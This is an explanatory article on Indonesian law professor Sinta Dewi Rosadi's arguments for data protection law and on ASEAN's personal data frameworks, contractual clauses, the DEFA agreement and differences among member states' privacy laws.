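# Sinta Dewi Rosadi on data protection and AI rules in ASEAN

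## Rosadi's case for privacy law with a regional basis

Sinta Dewi Rosadi is an Indonesian law professor at Universitas Padjadjaran in Bandung. She works on data protection law, which governs what governments and companies may do with information about people. For years before Indonesia passed a general data protection law in 2022, she argued that the country needed one and that it should follow international standards. She based part of her argument on Indonesia's membership in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

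Rosadi has served on the United Nations Privacy Advisory Group and done research with Privacy International, a British campaign group, and the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, according to the International Institute of Communications' profile *Sinta Dewi Rosadi (Dr)*. She chaired her faculty's Cyber Law Centre for some years. Tasya Safiranita now heads its successor, and Rosadi is still a member, according to Universitas Padjadjaran's *Center for Cyber Law and Digital Transformation Studies*.

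Rosadi has also helped to write the law she studies. *Sinta Dewi Rosadi*, an author profile in The Conversation, mentions work on Indonesian legislation about information technology, data protection and freedom of information. In October 2015, the communications ministry and the Cyber Law Centre finished writing the academic draft, a study setting out the reasons for the data protection bill. The president did not send the bill to parliament until January 2020. On 1 July that year, a committee invited five experts, including Rosadi, to comment, according to minutes from Indonesia's House of Representatives (DPR RI, 2020). The bill became Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection, the PDP Law.

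Her books, some published under the shorter name Sinta Dewi, include a 2009 study of privacy in e-commerce under international law; *Cyber Law: Aspek Data Privasi Menurut Hukum Internasional, Regional dan Nasional* (2015), on data privacy in international, regional and national law; and a 2023 commentary on the PDP Law. In 2015 she also reviewed a survey of Asian privacy laws by Graham Greenleaf, whom she often cites. Garuda, an Indonesian index of scholarly articles, lists the review. With co-authors abroad, she has written on the right to be forgotten (2019) and on the 2020 version of the Indonesian bill (2023). Victoria University's *Rosadi, Sinta Dewi* lists both works.

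Rosadi makes this argument most clearly in two articles. She wrote *Protecting Privacy On Personal Data In Digital Economic Era* (2018) alone, for the Brawijaya Law Journal. She wrote *Perlindungan Privasi dan Data Pribadi dalam Era Ekonomi Digital di Indonesia* (2018), on privacy and personal data in Indonesia's digital economy, with her colleague Garry Gumelar Pratama for the journal Veritas et Justitia.

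### What a privacy law does, and what ASEAN can require

Personal data is information that identifies a person, directly or in combination with other information. Rosadi and Pratama give the example of a telephone number on a slip of paper. They write that the number alone is mere data because it does not identify its owner, but that it becomes personal data if the owner's name appears with it. The example is slightly oversimplified, since they also accept that a number can identify someone indirectly, and a phone company could quickly trace the subscriber.

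A data protection law places duties on the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Rosadi sums up these duties in eight principles. She draws them from the 1980 guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from the European Union's 1995 directive, and from the 2004 privacy framework of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum to which Indonesia belongs. Controllers should collect only what a lawful purpose requires, with the person's knowledge and consent. They should keep the data accurate, use it only for the stated purpose, and hold it no longer than necessary. They must also secure it, be open about what they hold, let people see and correct their own records, and be accountable for meeting these duties.

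A comprehensive law applies such duties to every field. A sectoral system, which Indonesia had until 2022, has separate rules for banking, health, telecommunications and other fields. Banks had to keep information about depositors and their deposits secret, with six exceptions, one of which let a bank's directors tell other banks about a customer's finances. Patients had a right to confidentiality, but the health law did not class medical data as sensitive data that needs stronger protection. The electronic transactions law required consent for the use of personal data through electronic media but did not cover paper records. It is also doubtful that a rule about depositors helps someone who only holds a credit card, and Rosadi reports that banks shared credit card customers' data with their agencies without the customers' knowledge.

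ASEAN cannot close gaps like these for its members. It works by consensus and has no legislature that can bind them, whereas the European Union can pass a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Southeast Asian governments can sign a treaty, which binds those that ratify it. More often they agree on a declaration or a framework, such as the ASEAN frameworks on personal data (2016) and digital data governance (2018), and each government then decides what to enact.

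### The human rights argument

In November 2012 the leaders of ASEAN's ten member states adopted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration in Phnom Penh. Its Article 21 protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence, "including personal data". Writing as Sinta Dewi, Rosadi discussed the Declaration in *Peranan Instrumen Hukum Internasional Regional dalam Melindungi Privasi di Kawasan ASEAN*, a paper on the role of regional legal instruments in protecting privacy. She places the Declaration in the same tradition as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, and the European and American human rights conventions. She concludes that by agreeing to the Declaration, Indonesia took on an obligation to regulate and protect human rights, including the right to privacy over personal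 data.

"Obligation" is a strong word for the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration. Rosadi explains in the Brawijaya article that conventions bind the states that ratify them, while a declaration has moral weight but no legal force. She suggests treating the ASEAN text as a first step towards binding rules, since the Universal Declaration was not a treaty either but became very influential and led to two binding covenants. The analogy is fair, but those covenants took eighteen years, and a Southeast Asian treaty would need the agreement of governments that were uneasy even about a non-binding text. Indonesia and the Philippines voiced concerns about some of its provisions on the eve of the signing, according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN Human Rights Declaration now and the road ahead* (2024). Rosadi also reports criticism from senior UN officials and hundreds of civil society groups, and cites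 critics who thought the Declaration undermined international human rights standards.

Rosadi's argument gets its legal force from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Indonesian constitution, so Indonesia would owe its citizens protection even without the Declaration. Indonesia has ratified the Covenant, which protects privacy and, unlike the Declaration, is binding. Article 28G of the constitution protects a person's self, family, dignity and possessions. It does not contain the word privacy, but Rosadi treats it as a basis for privacy law.

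The Declaration does expressly mention personal data, unlike the Covenant's privacy article and Article 28G. Rosadi writes in 2018 that most Asians have traditionally lived in communal societies that paid little attention to privacy, and that the idea of privacy as a human right came from the West. Because Southeast Asian governments signed the Declaration, they are in a poor position to dismiss the right as a foreign import. Members of a parliament could use this argument, but it is political and would probably carry no weight in court.

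### The argument from trade and trust

Rosadi's economic argument, made with Pratama, is that people who fear for their data will not buy online, so weak protection holds back the digital economy. Before the internet, people could protect private papers by locking them in a drawer or a safe. They cannot do this now that records of their health, finances, travel and shopping sit on servers in places they do not know. Indonesians had particular reasons for distrust. Telemarketers used bank customers' details without asking, and mobile operators collected family registration data from buyers of prepaid SIM cards because government policy pushed people to hand it over.

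It is unclear how much this distrust cost the economy. Rosadi and Pratama describe a linear correlation between such threats and growth, but they measure neither, and their source for low trust in online shops is a 2013 news report. Some of Rosadi's own figures also fit the claim poorly. In the Brawijaya article, she cites a forecast that the digital economy would contribute nearly 100 billion US dollars a year by 2025, and counts 370 million active SIM cards in a country of nearly 270 million people. The country had no general privacy law at the time. Growth might have been faster with one, but the two articles cannot show that.

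Her point about trade is stronger. Data moves between the European Union and the United States on condition that both sides provide equivalent protection, and Rosadi notes that the Union is Indonesia's largest market for exports other than oil and gas. Indonesian companies that want to do business in the Union have to meet its standards, whatever Indonesian law requires. Fajardin reported in *UU PDP Proses Transisi, Pakar Ingatkan Mitigasi Kegagalan Perlindungan Data Pribadi* (2023) that she was still making this argument at a seminar in Jakarta after the PDP Law had passed. She said that data privacy had become one of the main conditions in cross-border business agreements and that Indonesia needed the same standard as other countries.

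At that seminar she also recalled what the people who wrote the academic draft had seen when they looked abroad. African countries with low internet use already had laws. Within ASEAN, she said, Malaysia had gone first, then Singapore and Thailand, and she asked, "and Indonesia when?" Her recollection is not exact, because Thailand passed its law in 2019, four years after the draft, and she left out the Philippines, which legislated in 2012. But it suggests how the region can influence a parliament that ASEAN has no power to instruct, since the drafters looked at Indonesia's neighbours and did not want it to come last.

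Agus Sudibyo, who spoke at the same parliamentary hearing in 2020, saw a danger in copying the European standard, according to the minutes of DPR RI. He said that when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's present law, took effect, the big American platforms coped well because they had the technology, money and staff, while European media companies and banks suffered. Sudibyo thought the Indonesian bill came close to the GDPR and feared that Indonesian firms, including small ones, would suffer in the same way unless they prepared early. He did not oppose a law, but he raised the question of what compliance costs and who can afford it, which neither of Rosadi's 2018 articles addresses.

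### From two foreign models to a hybrid

Much of the Brawijaya article is about what kind of law Indonesia should have, and Rosadi begins with the United States and the European Union. American legislators regulate only the fields they think need it and trust industry to regulate itself in the rest. The Union has one law for the public and private sectors and treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It also had a commercial reason to adopt a common standard, because differences between its members' privacy laws made it hard to send information between countries and so hampered trade. This is where Rosadi comes closest in the article to a worked case for harmonisation, which means making the content of national laws more alike. ASEAN members face the same difficulty but have no common legislature to solve it.

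She then finds five similarities among the rules of international bodies, regions and individual countries:

- Regulators are moving towards standard rules.
- They give similar meanings to key terms such as "sensitive data" and "data controller".
- They share general principles.
- They cover private companies as well as public bodies, through legislation, self-regulation or a mixture that she calls co-regulation.
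- They treat adequate protection, above all for data that crosses borders, as a condition of international trade.

Rosadi mostly asserts these similarities, without country-by-country evidence. Her point about private companies is also broad enough to cover both states that pass strict statutes and states that let businesses regulate themselves. Still, the list explains why she thinks Indonesia can borrow terms and principles. If other countries already share them, a country that legislates late can adopt them and fit in.

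In the abstract of *Protecting Privacy on Personal Data in Digital Economic Era*, Rosadi announces a comparison with the practice of other ASEAN states, but the article has hardly any. She writes that Indonesia, compared with other ASEAN countries, lacks specific legislation, but in early 2018 most members lacked it, including Thailand and Vietnam. She mentions Singapore in passing, once as an exception to the rule that countries with privacy laws create an independent supervisory body. Rosadi and Pratama name Malaysia's 2010 act and Singapore's 2012 act without comparing their contents. Neither article mentions ASEAN's 2016 framework on personal data.

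Rosadi leans towards the European of the two foreign models. She argues that a comprehensive law gives certainty and holds both government and business to strict rules. She also argues that it suits a civil-law country, where legislation is a main source of law, and a country starting from nothing, because it contains both the principles and the mechanisms for applying them. She grants that every model has disadvantages but names none for this one.

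Rosadi's proposal includes a supervisory authority that would issue guidance, investigate complaints, oversee industry codes and mediate disputes before they reach a court. She wants it to be independent, even though the government would appoint and finance it, but does not explain how it would stay independent when a complaint is about the government. This is a practical concern because one of her own examples is the electronic identity card programme, in which the state gathered citizens' data without adequate protection.

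In her conclusion, Rosadi recommends what she calls a hybrid concept, with e-commerce particularly in mind. She combines approaches because technology has made personal information so easy to obtain and pass on. The base is legislation that applies international principles and standards, which she expects to encourage harmonisation and reduce conflicts between states. To this she adds a market approach, in which online businesses, through their associations, promise customers to follow fair information principles. She also includes privacy-enhancing technologies, which are technical tools that protect data by design, and a corporate code of conduct that binds a multinational company and all its affiliates, much like the "binding corporate rules" of European law.

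The model is a comprehensive law with extra layers, although its label could suggest a midpoint between the EU and US approaches. Rosadi wants the statute to cover government, business and individuals, with special rules for sectors that need them. The extra layers still matter for the region because a company code can cover data sent from Jakarta to an affiliate in Manila or Hanoi, whatever the local law, although it protects people only as far as the company follows it.

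Rosadi had already addressed the question in *Data Privacy* (2013), a paper on legal protection and model regulation in Indonesia that she presented at a conference in Bangkok. Its abstract includes the sentence about growing public awareness "within the last five years" that opens the 2018 abstract. She later applied the combination of comprehensive rules and self-regulation to artificial intelligence.

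### Three criteria for a privacy law

Rosadi and Pratama ask what any privacy law for a digital economy must achieve, and they set three criteria. One is that the law should tie individuals to the economic community. They observe that privacy usually distances a person from society, but online it can bring people into it, because those who trust that their data is safe are willing to take part.

Rosadi and Pratama also think the law should protect privacy as a positive right, which requires the state to act. A negative right only requires the state to refrain from certain acts, such as tapping telephones, and they think such restraint alone cannot protect people in a digital economy. This criterion is the strongest justification for a statute backed by an authority, but they explain it only in a few lines of their conclusion.

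Their remaining criterion is international character. Since data no longer stays within one jurisdiction, national law needs rules that work across borders. In their strict example, personal data should leave the country only with specific consent and only for a country with equivalent protection. The instruments they cite in support come from the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Union. In 2018, this rule might have let an Indonesian company send customer records to Malaysia, which had a general data protection law, but it would have stopped the company from sending them to Thailand or Vietnam, even if every customer had agreed.

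## ASEAN's data frameworks and transfer tools

The telecommunications and IT ministers of ASEAN's ten member states adopted the *Framework on Personal Data Protection* in Bandar Seri Begawan on 25 November 2016, before Rosadi published her two articles in 2018. Under the Framework, an organisation that sends personal data abroad should either obtain the person's consent to the transfer or take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient will protect the data consistently with the Framework's principles. An Indonesian company could therefore send customer records to a country without a general privacy law if its customers agreed or if the recipient signed a suitable contract. This rule is looser than the one Rosadi and Pratama proposed, which required both consent and equivalent protection.

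### The 2016 framework

The transfer rule is one of seven principles for organisations that handle personal data:

- Consent, notification and purpose: an organisation should tell people why it wants their data and get their consent, unless national law allows or requires it to go ahead without. A reasonable person should find the purpose appropriate.
- Accuracy: the data should be as accurate and complete as the purpose requires.
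- Security safeguards: an organisation should protect data against loss and against unauthorised access, use, alteration or destruction.
- Access and correction: people who ask should be able to see their data within a reasonable time and have errors corrected, unless national law provides otherwise.
- Transfers to another country: the organisation needs consent or has to take reasonable steps, as described above.
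- Retention: an organisation should stop keeping data in identifiable form once it has no legal or business need for it.
- Accountability: an organisation should answer for its compliance and explain its data protection policies on request.

These overlap heavily with Rosadi's eight principles. But the exception for national law is wide, because a government can remove the need for consent by passing any law that authorises the collection. The Framework also lacks a stricter rule for sensitive data, as Indonesia's health law did, and contains no duty to report data breaches.

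The ministers made the principles unenforceable. They called the Framework only "a record of the Participants' intentions" and ruled out any obligation under domestic or international law. Governments promise to "endeavour" to put the principles into their own laws, but they may exempt any sector and any government activity they choose. A government that is not ready can postpone applying the Framework by writing to the others, and any government can withdraw with six months' notice. Governments must settle disagreements through talks, without a tribunal or any other third party. The Centre for International Law in Singapore keeps a database of ASEAN documents, where *2016 ASEAN Framework on Personal Data Protection* lists the entry into force as "Not Applicable".

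A government that ignores the Framework faces at most questions from its neighbours, and its citizens cannot invoke the Framework against it. In Rosadi's example of the electronic identity card, Indonesia could have exempted the programme as a government activity, and even if it had not, a cardholder would have had no claim under the Framework.

### The 2018 framework

The ministers adopted a second text, the *Framework on Digital Data Governance*, in Bali on 6 December 2018. It covers both personal and non-personal data and sets four strategic priorities, with an initiative for each.

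| Strategic priority | What it involves | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Data life cycle and ecosystem | Accurate data, controlled access and security from collection to deletion | Data Classification Framework: common categories of data, with recommended protection for each |
| Cross-border data flows | Clear transfer rules, in proportion to the risk, and adequate protection after transfer | Cross Border Data Flows Mechanism, which states may join when they are ready |
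| Digitalisation and emerging technologies | Training, skills and infrastructure | Digital Innovation Forum, where companies and governments share technology and discuss regulation |
| Legal, regulatory and policy | Data protection laws, accountability and good practice | Data Protection and Privacy Forum, a yearly meeting for policymakers and regulators |

This time the ministers openly favoured harmonisation and wrote that data protection rules in particular needed it. They warned that fragmented safeguards could obstruct data flows and raise companies' costs. They said that states without data protection rules should work towards them, and that these states' sectoral policies could follow the 2016 principles in the meantime. The ministers also accepted that some restrictions on transfers protect people, but asked each government to review its own restrictions and keep them to a minimum.

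The 2018 text is no more binding than the first and has nearly the same exemptions. It adds only that governments should try to give regular progress updates to a working group, and later to the yearly forum. This may put some pressure on a government that has done nothing, as comparison with neighbouring countries put pressure on Indonesia's drafters, but governments have no legal duty to report.

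### From principles to contracts

In 2021 ASEAN's digital ministers approved two tools for companies, the Data Management Framework and the Model Contractual Clauses. Brunei's regulator, AITI, describes both as voluntary standards in *ASEAN Data Management Framework and Model Contractual Clauses on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

The Data Management Framework is a guide to handling data inside a company. It covers personal data and any other data the business generates, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A company that follows it sorts its data into categories, chooses controls that fit the risk of each and keeps checking that the controls work, according to Mondaq's *Finding harmony*. For instance, a bank would guard its customers' account records more closely than its published interest rates.

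The Model Contractual Clauses are template terms for a contract between a business that sends personal data abroad and the business that receives it. Their obligations come from the 2016 Framework, according to *Background on ASEAN DMF and MCCs*, a paper by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The Framework's principles do not bind governments, but companies can make them binding on each other by signing a contract that contains them.

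The clauses come in two versions. One is for a recipient that only processes data on the sender's behalf, such as a payroll firm. The other is for a recipient that decides how to use the data itself, making it a data controller too. The sender promises that it collected the data lawfully and may pass it on. The recipient promises to use the data only for the agreed purposes, keep it secure and tell the sender about a breach. Companies can adapt the clauses, including for transfers within one country or to countries outside ASEAN with similar principles.

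The person whose data is transferred is not a party to the contract. Suppose a hotel chain in Manila sends its guest list to a marketing firm in Phnom Penh, and the firm sells it. The hotel can sue the firm for breach of contract, but a guest can do so only if the contract or the governing law gives outsiders that right. The template's term on individual remedies is optional. If the companies leave it out, the guest would have to rely on national data protection law, most likely against the hotel, since Cambodia had no general data protection law at the end of 2025.

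Liu, Sengstschmid and Ge (2023), in *Facilitating Data Flows Across ASEAN*, identify three other weaknesses. The clauses set a fairly low standard of protection, which makes them less useful with partners in countries that have strict laws. A company that uses them still has to meet any further requirements in national law. The clauses are also not interchangeable with the European Union's standard contractual clauses. The study relies on work by Graham Greenleaf for the first and third points.

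Whether the clauses make a transfer lawful depends on the sender's country. Malaysia and Thailand accept them as a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*. Where national law does not recognise them, the contract may still bind the two companies, but the transfer could be illegal.

ASEAN and the European Commission have tried to reduce the mismatch between their clauses with a joint guide. The first part, from 2023, compares the two sets so that a company using one can see what it must add to meet the other. The second part, from 2024, gives examples of good practice. The guide is only advice, and a company sending data out of the European Union still needs the European clauses or another legal ground under the GDPR.

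ASEAN also planned a certification scheme as a second route for transfers. Under certification, an outside body examines a company's data practices and vouches for them, so the company does not have to prove itself separately to each partner. The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, which grew out of an APEC scheme, already works this way. Liu and colleagues cite industry groups that want both certification and the clauses to stay voluntary so that small firms do not face high costs.

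### How far companies use the clauses

The clauses are voluntary terms in private contracts, so it is hard to count the companies that use them, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues spoke to Grab, Microsoft, Huawei and P2D Solutions, a consultancy that advises small firms on data protection. They concluded that governments should first make the rules clearer and raise awareness of them, with special help for small companies. In *Data Without Borders* (2025), the Singapore Fintech Association calls for greater promotion and use of the clauses, which suggests that the industry thinks too few companies use them.

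The association surveyed 109 organisations between November 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 61% processed data within ASEAN, so there is a need for workable transfer tools. 73% expected strict transfer rules to raise their costs, and 61% expected to lose revenue. These are expectations about strict rules in general, not measured losses. Most of the organisations were financial companies, and 65% had at least 200 employees. The survey therefore gives less information about small firms without lawyers, which probably have the most to gain from a ready-made contract.

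### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

Southeast Asian ministers signed the binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It will enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Governments negotiated it from 2023 until May 2026 (Yeo 2026, *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?*). Its subjects include data flows, data protection, electronic payments, digital identity, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (Nuval 2026, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*).

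Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, calls DEFA the group's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement. ASEAN's earlier e-commerce agreement already contained commitments on data flows, localisation and personal data protection, as Digital Watch notes in *ASEAN agreement on e-commerce is signed in Singapore*. That agreement left out financial services, according to the OECD, so banks and payment companies could not benefit from its rules on data flows.

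A government that breaks a binding commitment violates international law, which gives the other members legal grounds to object that they did not have under the 2016 and 2018 frameworks. But treaties of this kind usually give claims to states rather than individuals, so an Indonesian customer whose data leaked in another member state would probably still need national law to get compensation.

How much DEFA can compel a government to do will also depend on its exceptions and dispute procedure. The OECD's comparison of other trade agreements shows how much these can differ. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links ASEAN states with China, Japan and other Asia-Pacific countries, lets a government restrict data flows to protect its essential security interests. Other members cannot dispute that decision, and the agreement's general dispute procedure does not cover its e-commerce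 chapter. Under the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that includes four ASEAN states, a restriction must not be greater than its purpose requires, and other members can challenge one that is. Although both agreements are treaties, the CPTPP gives companies much more protection against a sudden ban on transfers.

For most of 2026, people outside the negotiations could not check which model DEFA followed. The text was not yet public when the trade association techUK described the deal in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September these groups urged ASEAN to release the text and strengthen its privacy safeguards. The day after the signing, labour groups were still complaining about a lack of transparency and asking for public consultations, according to Daily Tribune's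 *DEFA*. Their complaint matters for data protection because the ministers promise both freer data flows and strong safeguards in their summaries, and only the detailed provisions can settle what happens when the two conflict.

Member states will also move at different speeds. Cepeda writes that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries could go ahead with particular projects and let others join later. Several governments might, for example, open data flows in one sector, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. The 2016 Framework already let states make separate agreements and delay participation. This flexibility stops the slowest member from holding up the rest, but it could leave companies with one set of rules for the early group and another for everyone else.

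Supporters hope the agreement will lift the region's digital economy to 2 trillion US dollars by 2030, about double the projection on existing trends in a 2023 study for ASEAN governments. In a newer report, which Cepeda also cites, Google, Temasek and Bain put the digital economy at 368 billion dollars in 2026 and expect it to pass 1 trillion only by 2035. Growing from 368 billion to 2 trillion by 2030 would require growth of more than 50% a year. The studies may define the digital economy differently, but the larger forecast is a poor guide to what DEFA will achieve.

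### Harmonisation or interoperability

People who want harmonisation usually begin with the cost of complying with many different laws. *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications* (Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa, 2025) describes a company whose home country lets it process customers' data to fulfil a contract. If the company expands into a country that requires explicit consent, it has to notify people, rewrite its privacy policy and change how it processes their data. Similar laws would save it that work. The Singapore Fintech Association therefore wants governments to align their privacy laws and to limit data localisation to clearly justified cases.

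Rosadi also favoured shared standards, but mainly to give people stronger protection, whereas the association is mainly concerned that restrictions hold back business. Harmonising ASEAN members' laws at the level of the 2016 principles could satisfy many companies while protecting people less than a European-style law would. Anyone who proposes harmonisation therefore has to specify how strict the common standard should be.

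Supporters of interoperability think governments should be free to keep different laws, as long as data can still move safely between countries. Watanabe and colleagues point to trade agreements and certification as ways to do this while respecting each country's right to regulate. The Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI) has proposed a "trusted data corridor" connecting data centres in two or more member states, which it says would give companies legal assurance while states keep their sovereign duties. According to ABLI, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project's proposals in January 2026. Interoperability is also quicker, since two companies can sign a contract without waiting for eleven governments to amend their laws.

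Some evidence suggests that this approach works. Liu and colleagues cite a study of the Safe Harbor arrangements, which let companies send personal data from the European Union and Switzerland to the United States. The study found that the arrangements increased trade in goods by 8%, although the privacy laws on each side remained very different. But a recipient's promise to protect data cannot stop its own government from demanding it. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the decision behind the EU arrangement, partly because American authorities had such broad access to the data.

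The OECD cites research that gives some support to harmonisation. The research found that countries that share an open approach to data flows trade more digital services with each other than countries whose approaches differ. This is only an association, and countries may have chosen similar rules because they already traded heavily. The finding also concerns pairs of open countries, so it does not suggest that two countries would gain by adopting the same restrictions.

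Many proposals combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues recommend harmonising existing national rules and signing bilateral agreements for now, and creating a common regional system for transfers in the long term. Even the most flexible transfer tool needs some support from national law. The OECD notes that a country without data protection rules puts no limits on transfers, but foreign companies may be unwilling to send data there. It placed Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in this group at the end of 2025.

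## Where national laws differ

ASEAN members with general data protection laws differ on what those laws require. *Beyond the Hype* (Chandana, Zaman and Rosadi, 2024) reviews laws in South and Southeast Asia for EngageMedia, a nonprofit that promotes digital rights. Rosadi wrote the chapters on Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, with an editorial contribution from Jamael Jacobs to the Philippine one. The other country chapters cover Sri Lanka, Nepal and Bangladesh.

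For this qualitative review, the researchers mainly read statutes, bills, national AI strategies and official circulars, and judged how well each country's law could limit the risks of AI. EngageMedia issued the review in September 2024 as "Draft Zero", a working document open to comments. It is a better guide to the content of the laws than to their enforcement, and it contains minor errors. For example, it gives Indonesia's electronic transactions law as Law No. 8 of 2011, but the correct number is Law No. 11 of 2008, as in DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Indonesia*.

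### Consent and sensitive data

Rosadi's chapter on Indonesia presents consent as the controller's basic duty under Article 20 of the PDP Law. But Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* lists consent as only one of six legal grounds for processing data. A lender can process a borrower's repayments because the loan contract requires it. A company can also rely on its legitimate interests, such as crime prevention, if it weighs them against the person's rights and records its reasoning. These details come from Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026, which implements the PDP Law.

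The Philippine act also offers several grounds for processing data, while Singapore requires consent by default, with exceptions for some business uses. In the summary of their 2024 review, the three researchers criticise vague exceptions in the Philippines and elsewhere, and mention Cambodia's draft law, under which a ministry alone would decide what counts as a controller's legitimate interest. A company with one app for the whole region therefore cannot assume that the ground it uses in the Philippines will be valid in Singapore or Cambodia.

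Countries also define sensitive data differently. Indonesia's class of "specific" data covers health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal finances, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Religion and marital status count as general data there. In the Philippines both are sensitive personal information, and Singapore's act has no separate sensitive class. An employer that keeps one staff database for all three countries has to treat an employee's marital status differently in each, or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

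The consequences of labelling data "specific" or "sensitive" also differ by country. Rosadi writes that Indonesia imposes stricter security and privacy duties for specific data. Chambers and Partners describes a weaker distinction. It says the PDP Law has no separate regime for such data, but handling it may require a controller to assess the risks or appoint a data protection officer. Rosadi writes that in the Philippines, sensitive data needs a stronger legal ground and better security, and penalties for offences involving it are generally heavier.

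### Breaches and government bodies

In Indonesia a controller must notify the people affected and the supervisory authority of a breach within 72 hours. Under Regulation 33, that period begins only when the controller has established the breach with certainty and on reasonable grounds. This gives companies time to investigate, but a company can also delay telling its customers by investigating slowly.

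Rosadi found that Indonesia's criminal penalties covered only deliberate abuse. A negligent controller faced administrative sanctions, and she thought it was unclear how victims could obtain a remedy. The law gives people a right to claim compensation, so the problem is mainly the lack of a procedure for claiming it.

Rosadi was more worried about the state. The PDP Law applies to public bodies, but she found no accountability mechanism for breaches by government agencies. She cites a ransomware attack on Indonesia's National Data Center that affected at least 230 public agency servers, and a leak from PeduliLindungi, the government's Covid-19 app. When she wrote, the authorities had not publicly investigated or prosecuted either case.

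Philippine law does the opposite and punishes public officers more severely. Rosadi writes that Singapore does not distinguish between those responsible for a breach, but this is too favourable, because Singapore's act exempts public agencies, which follow separate rules. Malaysia's act also exempts the federal and state governments. The ASEAN frameworks let governments exempt themselves too, so a common regime based on present practice would bind companies far more than states.

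### Who supervises

The Philippines' National Privacy Commission investigates violations, issues circulars and advises on the law. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission decides cases and publishes guidelines. Indonesia's PDP Law provides for an authority with similar powers, but the government had not created it when Rosadi wrote in 2024.

The law also gives the future authority little independence from the government. Under Article 58, the president designates the authority and it answers to the president, according to the text quoted in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), a judgment of Indonesia's Constitutional Court. Unlike Rosadi's 2018 proposal, the 2024 review explains how an authority could stay independent. Its three researchers recommend open selection on merit, staff who are not civil servants, and a budget and administration separate from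 the presidency, with Brazil's authority as a model. Article 58 could accommodate the first two recommendations, but the third is hard to reconcile with an agency that answers to the president.

The independence of Indonesia's data protection authority also matters to neighbouring countries. Article 60 lets the authority work with foreign regulators on cross-border violations and decide whether transfers abroad meet the law's conditions. A regulator in Manila investigating a leak in Jakarta needs an Indonesian counterpart, preferably one independent enough to investigate a government ministry.

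### Transfers and localisation

Rosadi's three chapters have no section on sending data abroad, although differences here do the most to obstruct a common regime:

- The Philippine act keeps the sender responsible for the data wherever it goes and sets no test for the destination country.
- Singapore's act requires the sender to make sure that the recipient protects the data to a comparable standard.
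- Thailand's act requires adequate protection in the destination country, with exceptions that include consent, and also accepts suitable safeguards.
- Malaysia amended its act in 2024 and dropped the idea of a ministerial list of approved countries. Senders can now judge for themselves whether a country's law is similar enough to Malaysia's.
- Vietnam's personal data law, in force since January 2026, generally requires the sender to assess the impact of a transfer and file the assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first one.

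A well-drafted contract could satisfy much of what the Philippine, Singaporean and Thai rules require, but it could not replace the Vietnamese filing, which is a duty to the state.

Data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, is harder to reconcile with a common regime because companies cannot remove it by contract. The OECD, in *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (2023), counted 100 such measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of them combined a local storage duty with a ban on sending the data abroad. Where the law requires only a local copy, a company can still use a foreign processor, but it must pay for a second set of servers.

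In Indonesia, Government Regulation No. 71 of 2019 requires public operators of electronic systems to store their data in the country, according to the legal site Global Law Experts. Vietnam went further in 2022 and extended local storage requirements to domestic companies. Local storage makes data easier for national authorities to reach but does little by itself to keep criminals out, although governments often defend it as a protection for citizens. The attack on Indonesia's National Data Center, for example, hit servers inside the country.

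### Indonesia's three grounds for transfer

Rosadi studied Indonesia's draft rules before parliament passed them. In *Indonesia's personal data protection bill, 2020*, Rosadi, Noviandika and colleagues (2023) asked whether the bill met the needs of the new digital economy, a question close to the one she and Pratama had raised in 2018. The paper covers the 2020 bill, but companies now have to follow Article 56 of the law parliament passed in 2022.

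Penasthika (2026) explains in *Cross-Border Personal Data Transfers* that Article 56 of Indonesia's data protection law sets out three grounds for a transfer, which a controller must try in order. The controller first checks whether the destination country protects personal data at least as well as Indonesia does. If it does not, the controller must ensure adequate and binding protection by other means, such as a contract. The controller may rely on the person's consent only if it cannot do that either.

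This order falls between Rosadi and Pratama's strict rule and ASEAN's 2016 framework, which lets a company choose consent from the start. Putting consent last makes sense because a customer who clicks "agree" cannot check a foreign company's security.

Trade talks with the United States led to a challenge to Article 56 in the Constitutional Court. In July 2025 the White House announced that Indonesia would provide certainty about moving personal data to the United States. The petitioner objected that Article 56 let companies decide whether a foreign country's protection was adequate, without parliament's involvement. The petitioner asked the Court to require a treaty approved by parliament for transfers to countries such as the United States, and to require that people be told the risks and give consent before their data went to countries with inadequate protection.

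The Court rejected the whole petition on 19 January 2026. It classed transfers as administrative and technical work for the executive, so parliament does not have to approve them or assess foreign laws. The Court also saw no need to add a duty to warn people of the risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Constitutional Court affirmed constitutionality of Article 56 of Personal Data Protection Law*. It held that the sender must verify the level of protection abroad and that the supervisory authority must take an active part. Penasthika points out that this authority did not yet exist.

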